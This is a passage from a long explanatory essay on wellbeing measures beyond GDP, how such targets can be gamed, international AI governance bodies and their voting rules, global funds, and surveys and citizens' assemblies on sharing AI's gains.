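In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, unpaid care work, the richest 1%'s share of wealth, and greenhouse gas emissions. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's existing targets, so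 many countries could start with data they already have.

The experts could not agree on a headline number to publish beside GDP. One option they considered adjusts average household income for inequality. A simple version would use the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all:

adjusted income = average income × (1 − country's Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

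With a reference Gini of 0.35, a country with an average income of $10,000 would score about $7,700 if its Gini were 0.50 and about $11,500 if it were 0.25. Another option would also subtract an amount for poor health or a polluted environment, based on how much people care about each. This resembles the equivalent income method and needs the same estimates of how much income people would give up for better health or a cleaner environment.

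The group cited New Zealand's wellbeing budgets as an example of how to make such measures last, although the repeal had become law a month earlier. It also recommended measuring how countries affect one another. Without such indicators, an American dashboard would include the savings of the insurer's customers in Ohio but not Lorna's lost wages.

Governments are also divided, with some wanting no headline number, others a few, and others a single index, according to the United Nations (2026). In November, Spain and Malaysia were leading consultations to prepare for negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

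### Three designs for a world target

A global wellbeing target could be a single index, a dashboard of separate measures, or a set of minimum thresholds that everyone should reach. Each option avoids some of the objections to the other two.

| Design | Objection it avoids | Objection it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| One index | Many separate measures give no overall verdict | Its weights impose one idea of a good life on everyone |
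| Dashboard | One number hides losses in health, culture or friendship | Governments can point to whichever measures improved |
| Minimum thresholds | Many tiny gains can outweigh one person's ruin | Losses above the minimum don't count |

Supporters of a single wellbeing index think no other design could compete with GDP for attention. United Nations University argues that scattered indicators become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions. But there is no agreed basis for weighting the components of a single index. An index based on average life satisfaction alone would depend partly on how people in each country use the scale.

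A dashboard suits people who disagree about what wellbeing is. The Kichwa-speaking town could add the share of teenagers who speak Kichwa to its dashboard without anyone having to decide how many dollars the language is worth. If incomes rose while the language declined, the town would still have to decide which mattered more.

Minimum thresholds need the least agreement, because people with very different ideas of a good life can accept that children should survive, learn to read and have clean water. Differences in how people use rating scales don't affect these measures, and people who have learned to want little still count as deprived if they fall below the thresholds. But Lorna's family stays above UNDP's poverty threshold, so a target based on it wouldn't count any of her loss.

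Thresholds seem the best choice for a target that all countries share, with national dashboards to track wellbeing above them. The designs can also be combined, as in Bhutan's index, which turns thresholds into a single number.

### Higher scores without better lives

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. When English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so the clock would not start. Similarly, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that when Chicago schools had to get more pupils over a pass mark, pupils near the mark improved, while the weakest gained little or nothing.

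International rankings are also vulnerable to manipulation. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff, under pressure, had altered data in ways that improved China's position.

Wellbeing scores could be even easier to manipulate. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives about half a step lower on the ladder when Gallup asked them about politics first. In a country of 10 million adults, a statistics office that moved the political questions to the end could report a gain of 5 million WELLBYs a year, worth £65 billion at the British price, without improving anyone's life.

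AI products give governments new ways to raise wellbeing scores. The UN dashboard counts people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, and a companion chatbot might reduce that number. In a four-week trial of about 1,000 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people, though heavy users may have differed from the start. A government that handed out these chatbots and checked people's mood the next day could miss such an effect.

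Whether this would be gaming the target depends on what wellbeing is taken to be. If a widower enjoys his evenings with a chatbot and would otherwise be miserable, someone who thinks only feelings matter would say his life has improved. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would say that he still lacks it.

The most useful remedy is to have an independent body run the survey, with fixed questions in a fixed order, and let outsiders check the data. The UN experts also want outside analysis where governments have a conflict of interest. Interviewers should visit randomly chosen homes, because AI can now fill in online questionnaires convincingly.

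Britain has a different safeguard. Officials estimate how much a programme improved people's lives from past evidence on how circumstances such as unemployment affect life satisfaction, rather than by asking the participants. This means a department can't raise its result by coaching them. But there may be no past evidence on a new AI product.

Anchoring vignettes, which ask people to rate an invented person's life, can show when a publicity campaign has only made people grade more generously, because their ratings of the invented life will rise too. Vignettes can't detect a temporary good mood, so researchers also need to return months later and check things that are harder to fake, such as illness and time spent with friends. It would also help not to tie bonuses and aid payments directly to survey scores, although governments would then have less reason to improve the scores.

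### Yearly surveys and faster change

Bhutan waited seven years between its last two happiness surveys. The UN experts want countries to update their indicators at least once a year, but several indicators have an average delay of two to four years. Lorna could lose her job before officials saw any sign of trouble in the figures.

Faster surveys are possible. Britain's statistics office was already publishing wellbeing estimates every quarter, and during the 2020 lockdown it began asking about wellbeing every week. It found that about half of adults were highly anxious in late March, compared with about a fifth at the end of 2019.

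That shock hit almost everyone at once, but AI may hit one occupation at a time. Suppose 500,000 of the roughly 75 million adults in the Philippines lost call-centre jobs and each fell two points on the ladder, as Lorna did. The national average would fall by 0.013 points. To detect that reliably, the government would need to interview about 170,000 people before the layoffs and as many afterwards. Following 1,000 call-centre workers over time would be far cheaper and would show the damage clearly, but officials would have to guess in advance which occupations to follow.

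Job advertisements, benefit claims and cancelled contracts change sooner than survey results. A government could agree beforehand to start paying laid-off workers when such figures cross a set level, then use surveys to decide whether the payments are enough. Paying Lorna half her old wage for three months would cost $750. If the alarm proved false, the government would have spent little because few people would have lost their jobs. If it waited two years for the wellbeing figures, Lorna would already have given up the flat and moved her children to the village.

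## International bodies and whom they represent

The Philippine government would need money to pay Lorna within weeks of her losing her job, but under present tax rules it can't tax much of the profit AI companies make in the country. It would have to use international bodies, where governments speak for their people, to ask for a share. Several international bodies for AI took shape in 2026, but most can only publish findings or hold meetings.

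### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The United States voted against the panel, saying the UN was overreaching.

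In its first report, presented in July, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with each other, but it also means the panel won't advise on how to divide AI's gains.

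The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Companies, researchers and campaigners can take part alongside governments. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. At least 30 UN member states therefore sent no delegation.

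The Geneva meeting ended with a nonbinding summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it; gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few if any governments would reject any of these points, which is probably why the co-chairs could list them.

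The preparations showed more disagreement. Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In a later discussion of the summer's meetings, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI's direction, while others found it too abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate to meet after that.

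### What developing countries want

In *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre calls for access to computing power, transfers of technology, and a share of the benefits from data that people in developing countries supplied and companies used to train models. It also wants governments to remain the main decision-makers on AI, developing countries to build publicly owned AI systems together, and working groups to meet between the yearly sessions. At the Geneva meeting, it asked for commitments backed by money and measurable progress, according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

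Some of the South Centre's requests are meant to make meetings easier to attend. A small foreign ministry can't follow dozens of overlapping AI forums, and its delegates may struggle to get visas or pay for flights. The South Centre wants help with travel and regional consultations in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and its policy brief proposes holding the third Dialogue in the Global South. These changes would cost little and could matter more to Malawi than its formal right to attend.

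The claim to a share of the benefits from data is harder to turn into a fair payment, because paying countries according to how much they contribute would favour those that are already rich.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He wants it to guarantee every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", but contributions would be voluntary. The fund was still a proposal in May 2026, according to the South Centre's brief.

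The fund's $3 billion is less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world, and 1/400 of a global dividend of 1% of world output. What it could achieve would depend on what it bought. The South Centre's brief puts the cost of building data centres in Asia, at the lower end, at $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. At that price the fund would pay for 500 to 600 megawatts, about half the planned size of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the chips would cost extra. It could instead pay for tutoring for 600 million pupils at $5 each, which is what the maths tutor Rori cost in Ghana. Governments that want independence from foreign suppliers might choose the data centres, while parents might choose the tutor, so it matters who would sit on the fund's board.

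### A Chinese organisation and a British proposal

China has created an international body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. It is independent of the UN, though its founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

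A council of member states makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Any state may join. The first 37 members included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Russia, but not India, the Philippines or Malawi. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that those 37 countries contain nearly half the world's people, but their populations add up to about 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

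WAICO's priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI tools with those that can supply them. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that membership won't place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. These terms make joining easy, but they also suggest that WAICO can't compel its members, including China, to share anything.

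WAICO may have more influence through technical standards, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists among its main functions. A country that builds its systems to Chinese standards will find it easier to buy from Chinese companies later and harder to switch to other suppliers. SESEC calls it an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

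Still, many governments may like what China is offering. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes a package centred on training and infrastructure. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first need to take part in the AI economy.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a different kind of agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and will use the position to seek the compact. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office. The G20 works by consensus and its statements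 aren't legally binding. The Philippines is not a member, and Malawi is represented only through the African Union.

| Body | Who decides | What it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts decide what to report | Evidence |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody; the co-chairs write a summary | Discussion |
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Not yet agreed | Money, if donors contribute |
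| WAICO | A council of member states | Training and technology, if members offer them |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 governments, by consensus | Shared principles on safety and use |

### How to count votes

If governments create a body that controls money or computing power, they will have to agree on a voting rule. India has about 1.46 billion people and Tuvalu, an island state in the Pacific, has about 10,000. The table shows how four rules would treat the two countries.

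| Rule | India's votes for each vote of Tuvalu's | How much one Tuvaluan counts against one Indian |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 1 | 146,000 |
| Votes in proportion to population | 146,000 | 1 |
| Votes in proportion to the square root of population | 382 | 382 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | About 90 | About 1,600 |

Giving each state one vote protects small countries, but states with only about 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly. A small state's vote can also be bought. In 2009 Nauru, which then had about 10,000 people, recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia as independent, reportedly in return for $50 million in Russian aid.

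Voting by population treats people equally, but it would give India and China together 35% of the votes. It also wouldn't guarantee much for the poorest. The 811 million people in extreme poverty are a tenth of humanity, so even if all their governments voted in their interest, everyone else could outvote them.

The mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946. He asked how likely one person's vote is to decide what their country does. If n people each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin, the chance that the others split evenly is roughly

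0.8 / √n

If everyone is counted as a voter, one person's chance of deciding their country's position is about 1 in 125 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India. The Tuvaluan's chance is 382 times the Indian's, so the two people have about the same influence on the result if India's position carries 382 times as much weight as Tuvalu's.

Real voters follow parties, regions and religions rather than choosing independently at random, so near-ties in large countries are rarer than Penrose's formula predicts, and one person's vote there is even less likely to be decisive. Andrew Gelman and colleagues found in 2004 that elections don't follow the square-root pattern, which is an argument for making voting weights closer to proportional to population. Penrose's reasoning also assumes that a government does what most of its citizens want. Even so, the square-root rule is a reasonable compromise between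 giving every state an equal vote and weighting votes by population.

The IMF gives every member the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 units of its quota, the amount it pays in. The formula that guides quotas weights the size of a member's economy at 50%, its openness at 30%, the variability of its trade and capital flows at 15%, and its reserves at 5%. India has about 2.6% of the votes, and the United States, with less than a quarter as many people, has about 16.5%. The United States therefore has about 27 times as many votes per person as India. It can also block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85% of the votes.

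Quotas also affect who gets money. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion in new reserves and distributed them by quota. The United States received about $113 billion, and all low-income countries together received about $21 billion. A global AI fund that used the same rule would send most of its money to rich countries.

A utilitarian has reason to start with votes in proportion to population, since that rule gives everyone equal weight. Someone who thinks, like David Miller, that nations are entitled to make their own decisions has more reason to give each state one vote. Donors will usually prefer something like the IMF's rule, and they can refuse to pay if they don't get it.

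### Donors and recipients on one board

Two large funds have tried to keep donors willing to pay without letting them control everything. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002. The Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change, approved its first projects in 2015. Both try to decide by consensus and vote only when that fails.

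| | Global Fund | Green Climate Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor side | 8 seats for governments, 1 for business, 1 for private foundations | 12 seats for developed countries |
| Recipient side | 7 seats for governments | 12 seats for developing countries |
| Affected communities and charities | 3 seats on the recipient side | Observers, who may speak but not vote |
| What a vote needs to pass | Two-thirds of each side | Four-fifths of all votes, with fewer than four against from either side |

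The Global Fund's board has ten voting members from donors and ten from the countries and organizations that implement its grants, and four members of either group can block a decision. One of the seats in the second group belongs to people living with or affected by AIDS, tuberculosis or malaria, who can ask ministers questions that their own health ministry might prefer to avoid. They also sit on the national committees that apply for most of the fund's grants. The fund pays for services for drug users and sex workers, whom some governments would rather not help.

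The Global Fund estimates that the programmes it supports have saved 70 million lives, a modelled figure that includes the work of governments and other donors. A 2015 study by Isabel Yan and colleagues compared countries over time and linked the fund's grants to faster falls in adult deaths and in child deaths from malaria. This is better evidence that the money helped, but it can't show how much the communities' seats contributed, because there is no otherwise identical fund without them to compare.

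A seat doesn't always bring influence. Anuj Kapilashrami and Barbara McPake found in 2013 that the fund's arrangements for including local groups in India often reinforced existing hierarchies and made organisations compete for money. The larger and better-connected groups had the advantage, as local elites do when a village decides for itself what a good life is.

The Green Climate Fund shows how giving rich and recipient countries equal numbers of board seats can affect decisions. The fund aims to spend half its money on helping countries adapt to climate change, and at least half of that in the poorest countries, small island states and Africa. Less than a third of rich countries' other climate finance goes to adaptation, so recipients seem to have influenced the fund's priorities. But equal sides can also block each other. A board meeting in July 2018 ended without approving any projects,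 and the fund's director resigned. The board agreed on its voting rule a year later. Most of the fund's money still reaches countries through international banks and agencies rather than local organisations.

Neither fund's recipients can vote to make donors pay. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion for 2026 to 2028 and had pledges of about $11.3 billion at its main conference in November 2025. It had already cut $1.4 billion from existing grants that year because donors were slow or unwilling to pay. A Global Fund for AI that depended on voluntary gifts would have the same weakness, even if its board were arranged fairly. Company shares or a legally binding levy would make its income more secure.

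### Governments that don't speak for their citizens

All these voting rules are based on the assumption that a delegate represents the people of a country, but about seven in ten people live under autocracies, according to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy. It can also be unclear who counts as the government. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the UN let the ousted government's ambassador keep the country's seat for years, but an army-backed government signed WAICO's agreement for Myanmar.

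Elected governments can also represent minorities poorly. Ecuador's delegate would represent the Kichwa community of Sarayaku, which had to take Ecuador to court to keep an oil company off its land. In the Philippines, officials seeking foreign investment might hesitate to demand a levy on foreign companies, even if it would benefit call-centre workers.

In the Geneva consultations, governments' priorities differed from those of the other groups. This may not show that governments represent the public poorly, because the other groups were mostly companies, researchers and campaigners who chose to take part, and they may represent the public no better. A farmer in Malawi might well agree with her government that getting AI tools matters more than regulating them.

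Defenders of state-based bodies reply that somebody has to run the clinics and schools, collect the taxes and answer for the results. Even an unelected ruler usually wants less unemployment in the capital. If governments had no role, companies and donors would probably fill the gap, and citizens of poor countries have even less influence over them than over their own governments.

An international body can also split each country's votes among different groups. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives every member state four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, who vote independently. A Filipino union leader could therefore vote for a fund for displaced workers while the government's delegates voted against it. Governments can nominate a compliant union, although the other delegates can challenge the choice. Another remedy is to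 ask citizens directly, through surveys or assemblies.

### Powerful states that stay away

International bodies have often failed when powerful states refused to cooperate, and AI is unusually concentrated. If the panel's figures are right, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva. It left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026 and gave up its board seat. A body that can't influence the United States or China might distribute very little.

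If the most powerful states stayed out of a body for sharing AI's gains, it would still need chips, models or profits that mostly belong to companies in those states. The usual answer is that rules can work without the most powerful states. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, China and Russia did not, and members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. However, those mines belonged to the members themselves, and the treaty has since lost Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which left out of fear of Russia.

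Offering powerful states more control is another way to get them to join. The United States has stayed in the IMF partly because it has a veto, but it can also use that veto to block reforms that would give poorer countries more say. A new fund that offered similar control could therefore get created but do little for Lorna. The Global Fund's rule is better for recipients because donors can block a decision they dislike but can't impose one.

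Rivalry also gives smaller countries some choice. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments that can turn to either side may get better terms, at least while both sides want them as partners. But Kazakhstan has minerals to offer, and many poor countries have less to bargain with.

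Countries where an AI company has customers could also raise money without waiting for the country where it is headquartered. In the earlier example, an American AI company with $100 billion in sales made 60% of them in 39 other countries. If those countries agreed on a 3% sales levy, they would collect $1.8 billion a year from that one company, more than half the amount Guterres wants for his fund. Customers would pay part of the levy through higher prices, and the United States might retaliate, as it did over Canada's planned tax, although Canada was acting alone rather than with other countries.

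## Asking the world's people directly

Governments hold the seats in nearly every body that could share out AI's gains, and many of those governments were not chosen in fair elections. Researchers, companies and campaigners have tried to reach people directly, through surveys, long interviews and assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery.

### What 1,041 people wanted

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey that asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what kind of economy they want if AI does much of the work. The group, which gathers public views on technology, ran the survey with the Windfall Trust, which already favoured some kind of global fund.

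Respondents chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. Respondents preferred the guaranteed job by 52% to 39%, with clear leads in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America and a narrower one in North America, 47% to 41%. People who were short of money also preferred the guaranteed job, except those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

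People who chose jobs mostly wrote about purpose, identity and companionship. The question specified a good job, and only 27% of respondents said their own job was good by their own definition, so many were choosing better work than they have. Still, their preference fits the experiment with Rohingya refugees, in which a job improved mental health more than the same amount of money did. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans also prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income.

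Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13% wanted payment for personal data that companies used without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common answer in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%, and narrowly in Europe. The reason affects who gets paid. Compensation would go to people like Lorna and might stop when they found new work, but if the benefits are shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, farmers in Malawi who had lost nothing would also be owed a share.

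Most respondents would have helped Malawi first, since 64% said a global fund should start with the regions where people are poorest, even if AI didn't cause their poverty. If money were tight, 55% would give larger amounts to fewer people in real need rather than small amounts to many.

For a worldwide fund, 69% of respondents wanted a large representative council in charge, but only 34% wanted its members elected. Another 48% would choose them mainly for their expertise, and 11% would have governments appoint them.

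### Public services at home, cash from the fund

Two of the answers seem to conflict. If AI automates many jobs, 57% of respondents want free public services for their community, such as health care, education and housing, and only 10% want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% wanted services for their community but didn't want the fund to provide help that way.

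The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. In the survey, 27% trusted their government to do what is right and 56% distrusted it. Corruption was the most common worry about a fund, named by 49%. A mother in Cebu might want a free clinic but ask for cash because she expects officials to steal the clinic's money.

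The difference between the questions could also produce these answers, because one is about what a community should have and the other is about what a distant fund would do well. Someone who trusts their government completely could still think a global body should send money and leave the clinics to the health ministry.

A follow-up survey could separate these explanations by offering respondents free services from an organisation they trust. If support for cash then fell sharply, distrust would be the main reason people had preferred cash. That would matter to the fund's designers, because cash would be people's second choice, and people might value honestly delivered services more.

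### Who answered

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had reliable internet access, most were urban, and 67% were under 35. More than half use AI every day, whereas Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in five of the world's working-age people use it at all. The average country had 16 respondents, too few to show anything about national opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the survey as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

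A random sample of this size would be accurate to within about three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point lead. It is less clear that a 60-year-old farmer without a phone would answer like a 28-year-old in Nairobi who earns money online. Among respondents aged 56 to 65, 79% agreed with a comment that many people on a guaranteed income would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep, so an older sample might have favoured jobs even more strongly.

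### Eighty thousand interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its AI model Claude to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* sorts their answers to a question about what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work. About 14% wanted personal growth or better health, and another 14% wanted help managing daily life. Only 9% mainly wanted a change in society, such as an end to poverty or disease, though asking what AI would do "for you" invites personal answers.

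Hopes differed by region, which supports the case for letting cultures set their own aims. People in Africa, South Asia and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business, often because they couldn't get funding. North Americans more often wanted relief from the mental load of organising their lives. East Asians were the most likely to want financial independence, and often connected it to looking after their parents.

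Unreliable answers were the most common fear (27%), followed by harm to jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human control (22%). People in sub-Saharan Africa were about twice as likely as North Americans to have no concerns. The Collective Intelligence Project found similar optimism there, with 80% of respondents expecting AI's benefits to reach their region. But both groups of respondents were already online and using AI. Anthropic also points out that losing a job to AI may seem abstract where few workplaces use it yet.

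The interview sample was very large but may still represent the world poorly. About 23,000 interviewees were North American and about 2,000 were from sub-Saharan Africa, so relative to population, North Americans were roughly 40 times as likely to take part. Everyone interviewed had found Claude useful enough to open an account. Anthropic wrote the questions, and its own product, Claude, conducted the interviews and classified the answers. The interviews are good evidence of the range of people's hopes but much weaker evidence of how common each hope is.

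### Would people pay?

Polls on international cooperation use more careful samples, but few mention AI. For the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), the polling company Focaldata surveyed 36,405 people in 34 countries. It found that 55% wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if this meant compromising on some national interests. Agreement ranged from 34% in Japan to 81% in India, and was 64% in the Philippines.

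But when the same people had to choose, 46% said their country should pursue its own interests even when others disagree, and 44% preferred compromise. People could approve of cooperation in the first question without giving up much, but in the second they had to rank it against something else they value.

People's answers depend on the information they are given as well as on the wording of the question. For the 2026 edition, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Seeking Security and Opportunity in a Stormy World*, pollsters told respondents about an estimate that over nine million more people could die by 2030 if cuts to foreign aid continue. Most people in every country surveyed, including 61% in the United States, then wanted governments to undo the cuts or give more aid than before. This shows that the argument is persuasive, but in a real campaign people would also hear opposing arguments.

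More people express concern than are willing to pay. UNDP's *Most of the world wishes to cooperate…* cites a French development agency survey in which about two in three people in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, feel concerned about the difficulties of people in developing countries. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 22,029 people in 31 countries. A little over four in ten agreed that their taxes should go towards solving global problems, up from just over a third in 2025, and fewer than three in ten disagreed. The samples differ, but one would expect such a gap when a question mentions taxes.

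The most useful survey questions include what a policy would cost. CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength* (2026) describes research that found nearly universal support for redistributing wealth worldwide, though support was higher in Europe than in the United States. One survey in this research, of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries, found substantial support for taxing the world's richest people to finance development in poor countries. It also found majority support for global redistribution, even in rich countries that would pay for it.

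The researchers then described a specific scheme to 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States. Under it, a worldwide limit on carbon emissions would fund a payment of about $30 a month to every adult on Earth, and a typical American would lose about $85 a month. Around three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it. The payment is about two and a half times the $145 a year that 1% of world output would provide, so this is some of the best evidence that a global dividend could win votes in the countries that paid for it.

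Even so, people can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. When Britain's government announced a cut in foreign aid in November 2020, the polling company YouGov found that about two-thirds of the public approved. Sharing abroad also competes with problems at home. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that adults in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's main problem. A politician could reasonably conclude that many voters would accept global sharing but few would punish a government for neglecting it.

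### The people nobody asked

These surveys cover different questions but leave out many of the same people.

| Subject | Who answered | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wealth | 1,041 people recruited online in 64 countries | People offline, and most older people |
| Hopes and fears about AI | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Anyone who doesn't use Claude |
| Compromise between countries | 36,405 members of online panels in 34 countries | People offline and low-income countries |
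| Taxes for global problems | 22,029 people online in 31 countries | People offline and low-income countries |
| Global redistribution | 40,680 people in 20 countries | Low-income countries |

Global Nation says that surveying low-income countries would have cost too much. Its respondents in India, Indonesia and several other middle-income countries were also mostly urban and better connected. Neither the Ipsos nor the Rockefeller poll included Malawi, which has more to gain from a global fund than almost any other country.

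Better coverage is possible. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) used 36 languages in 21 countries that contain 63% of the world's people. The research network Afrobarometer interviews people at home, in local languages, in most African countries. If such a survey cost $100,000 per country, covering about 25 low-income countries would cost $2.5 million, less than a thousandth of the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for his Global Fund for AI.

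### An assembly chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly gives a small group, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, time to study a question and agree on recommendations, whereas most polls record what people think before they have heard the arguments. In 2021 a coalition of researchers and campaigners held the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly for the whole world, to coincide with the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

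The organisers first drew 100 places at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations in each place approached people in the street or at home and put forward several who were willing to take part. A second lottery picked 100 members from this pool, so that together they roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change.

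The members met online for about 68 hours over 11 weeks. They heard from scientists and other witnesses and discussed the evidence in small groups, while local hosts helped with internet connections and interpreting. They then drafted and revised a joint declaration, whose proposals included making severe destruction of nature a crime.

Some members presented their work in Glasgow, and Guterres praised the project. But no government had promised to act on the declaration or reply to it, and the conference's final agreement doesn't mention it. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair had far more influence. In 2017 it recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Ireland's parliament had set up the assembly and promised in advance to consider its recommendations.

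A lottery represents the poorest people well as a group. An assembly of 100 should include about ten people in extreme poverty, many more than usually sit on an international board. It represents small countries less well, since each member stands for about 83 million people and Malawi would have less than a one in four chance of getting a seat. A close vote would also be weak evidence of world opinion. If 55% of the world's people held some view, there would be a 13% chance that fewer than half of 100 randomly chosen people held it.

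Companies have organised some of the larger discussions of AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and remained free to ignore the results. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on those rules. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The public had no say over the company's profits in either case.

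### Language models as interpreters and stand-ins

Language models could make worldwide consultation much cheaper. One person working full-time would have needed about 20 years to conduct Anthropic's interviews at half an hour each. Anthropic says Claude adapts its follow-up questions to each answer and speaks the participant's language, while researchers check its interpretations. The interviews covered 70 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and models tend to be least reliable in languages with little written text. An assembly that relied on a poor translation could misrepresent a Kichwa speaker without either side noticing.

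Models can also help a group find common ground. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people in Britain discuss divisive political questions in small groups. A model drafted a joint statement from the members' written opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The result is promising, although the participants all lived in one country. People need to be able to reject a summary, because a smoothly worded statement can leave out a minority's main objection.

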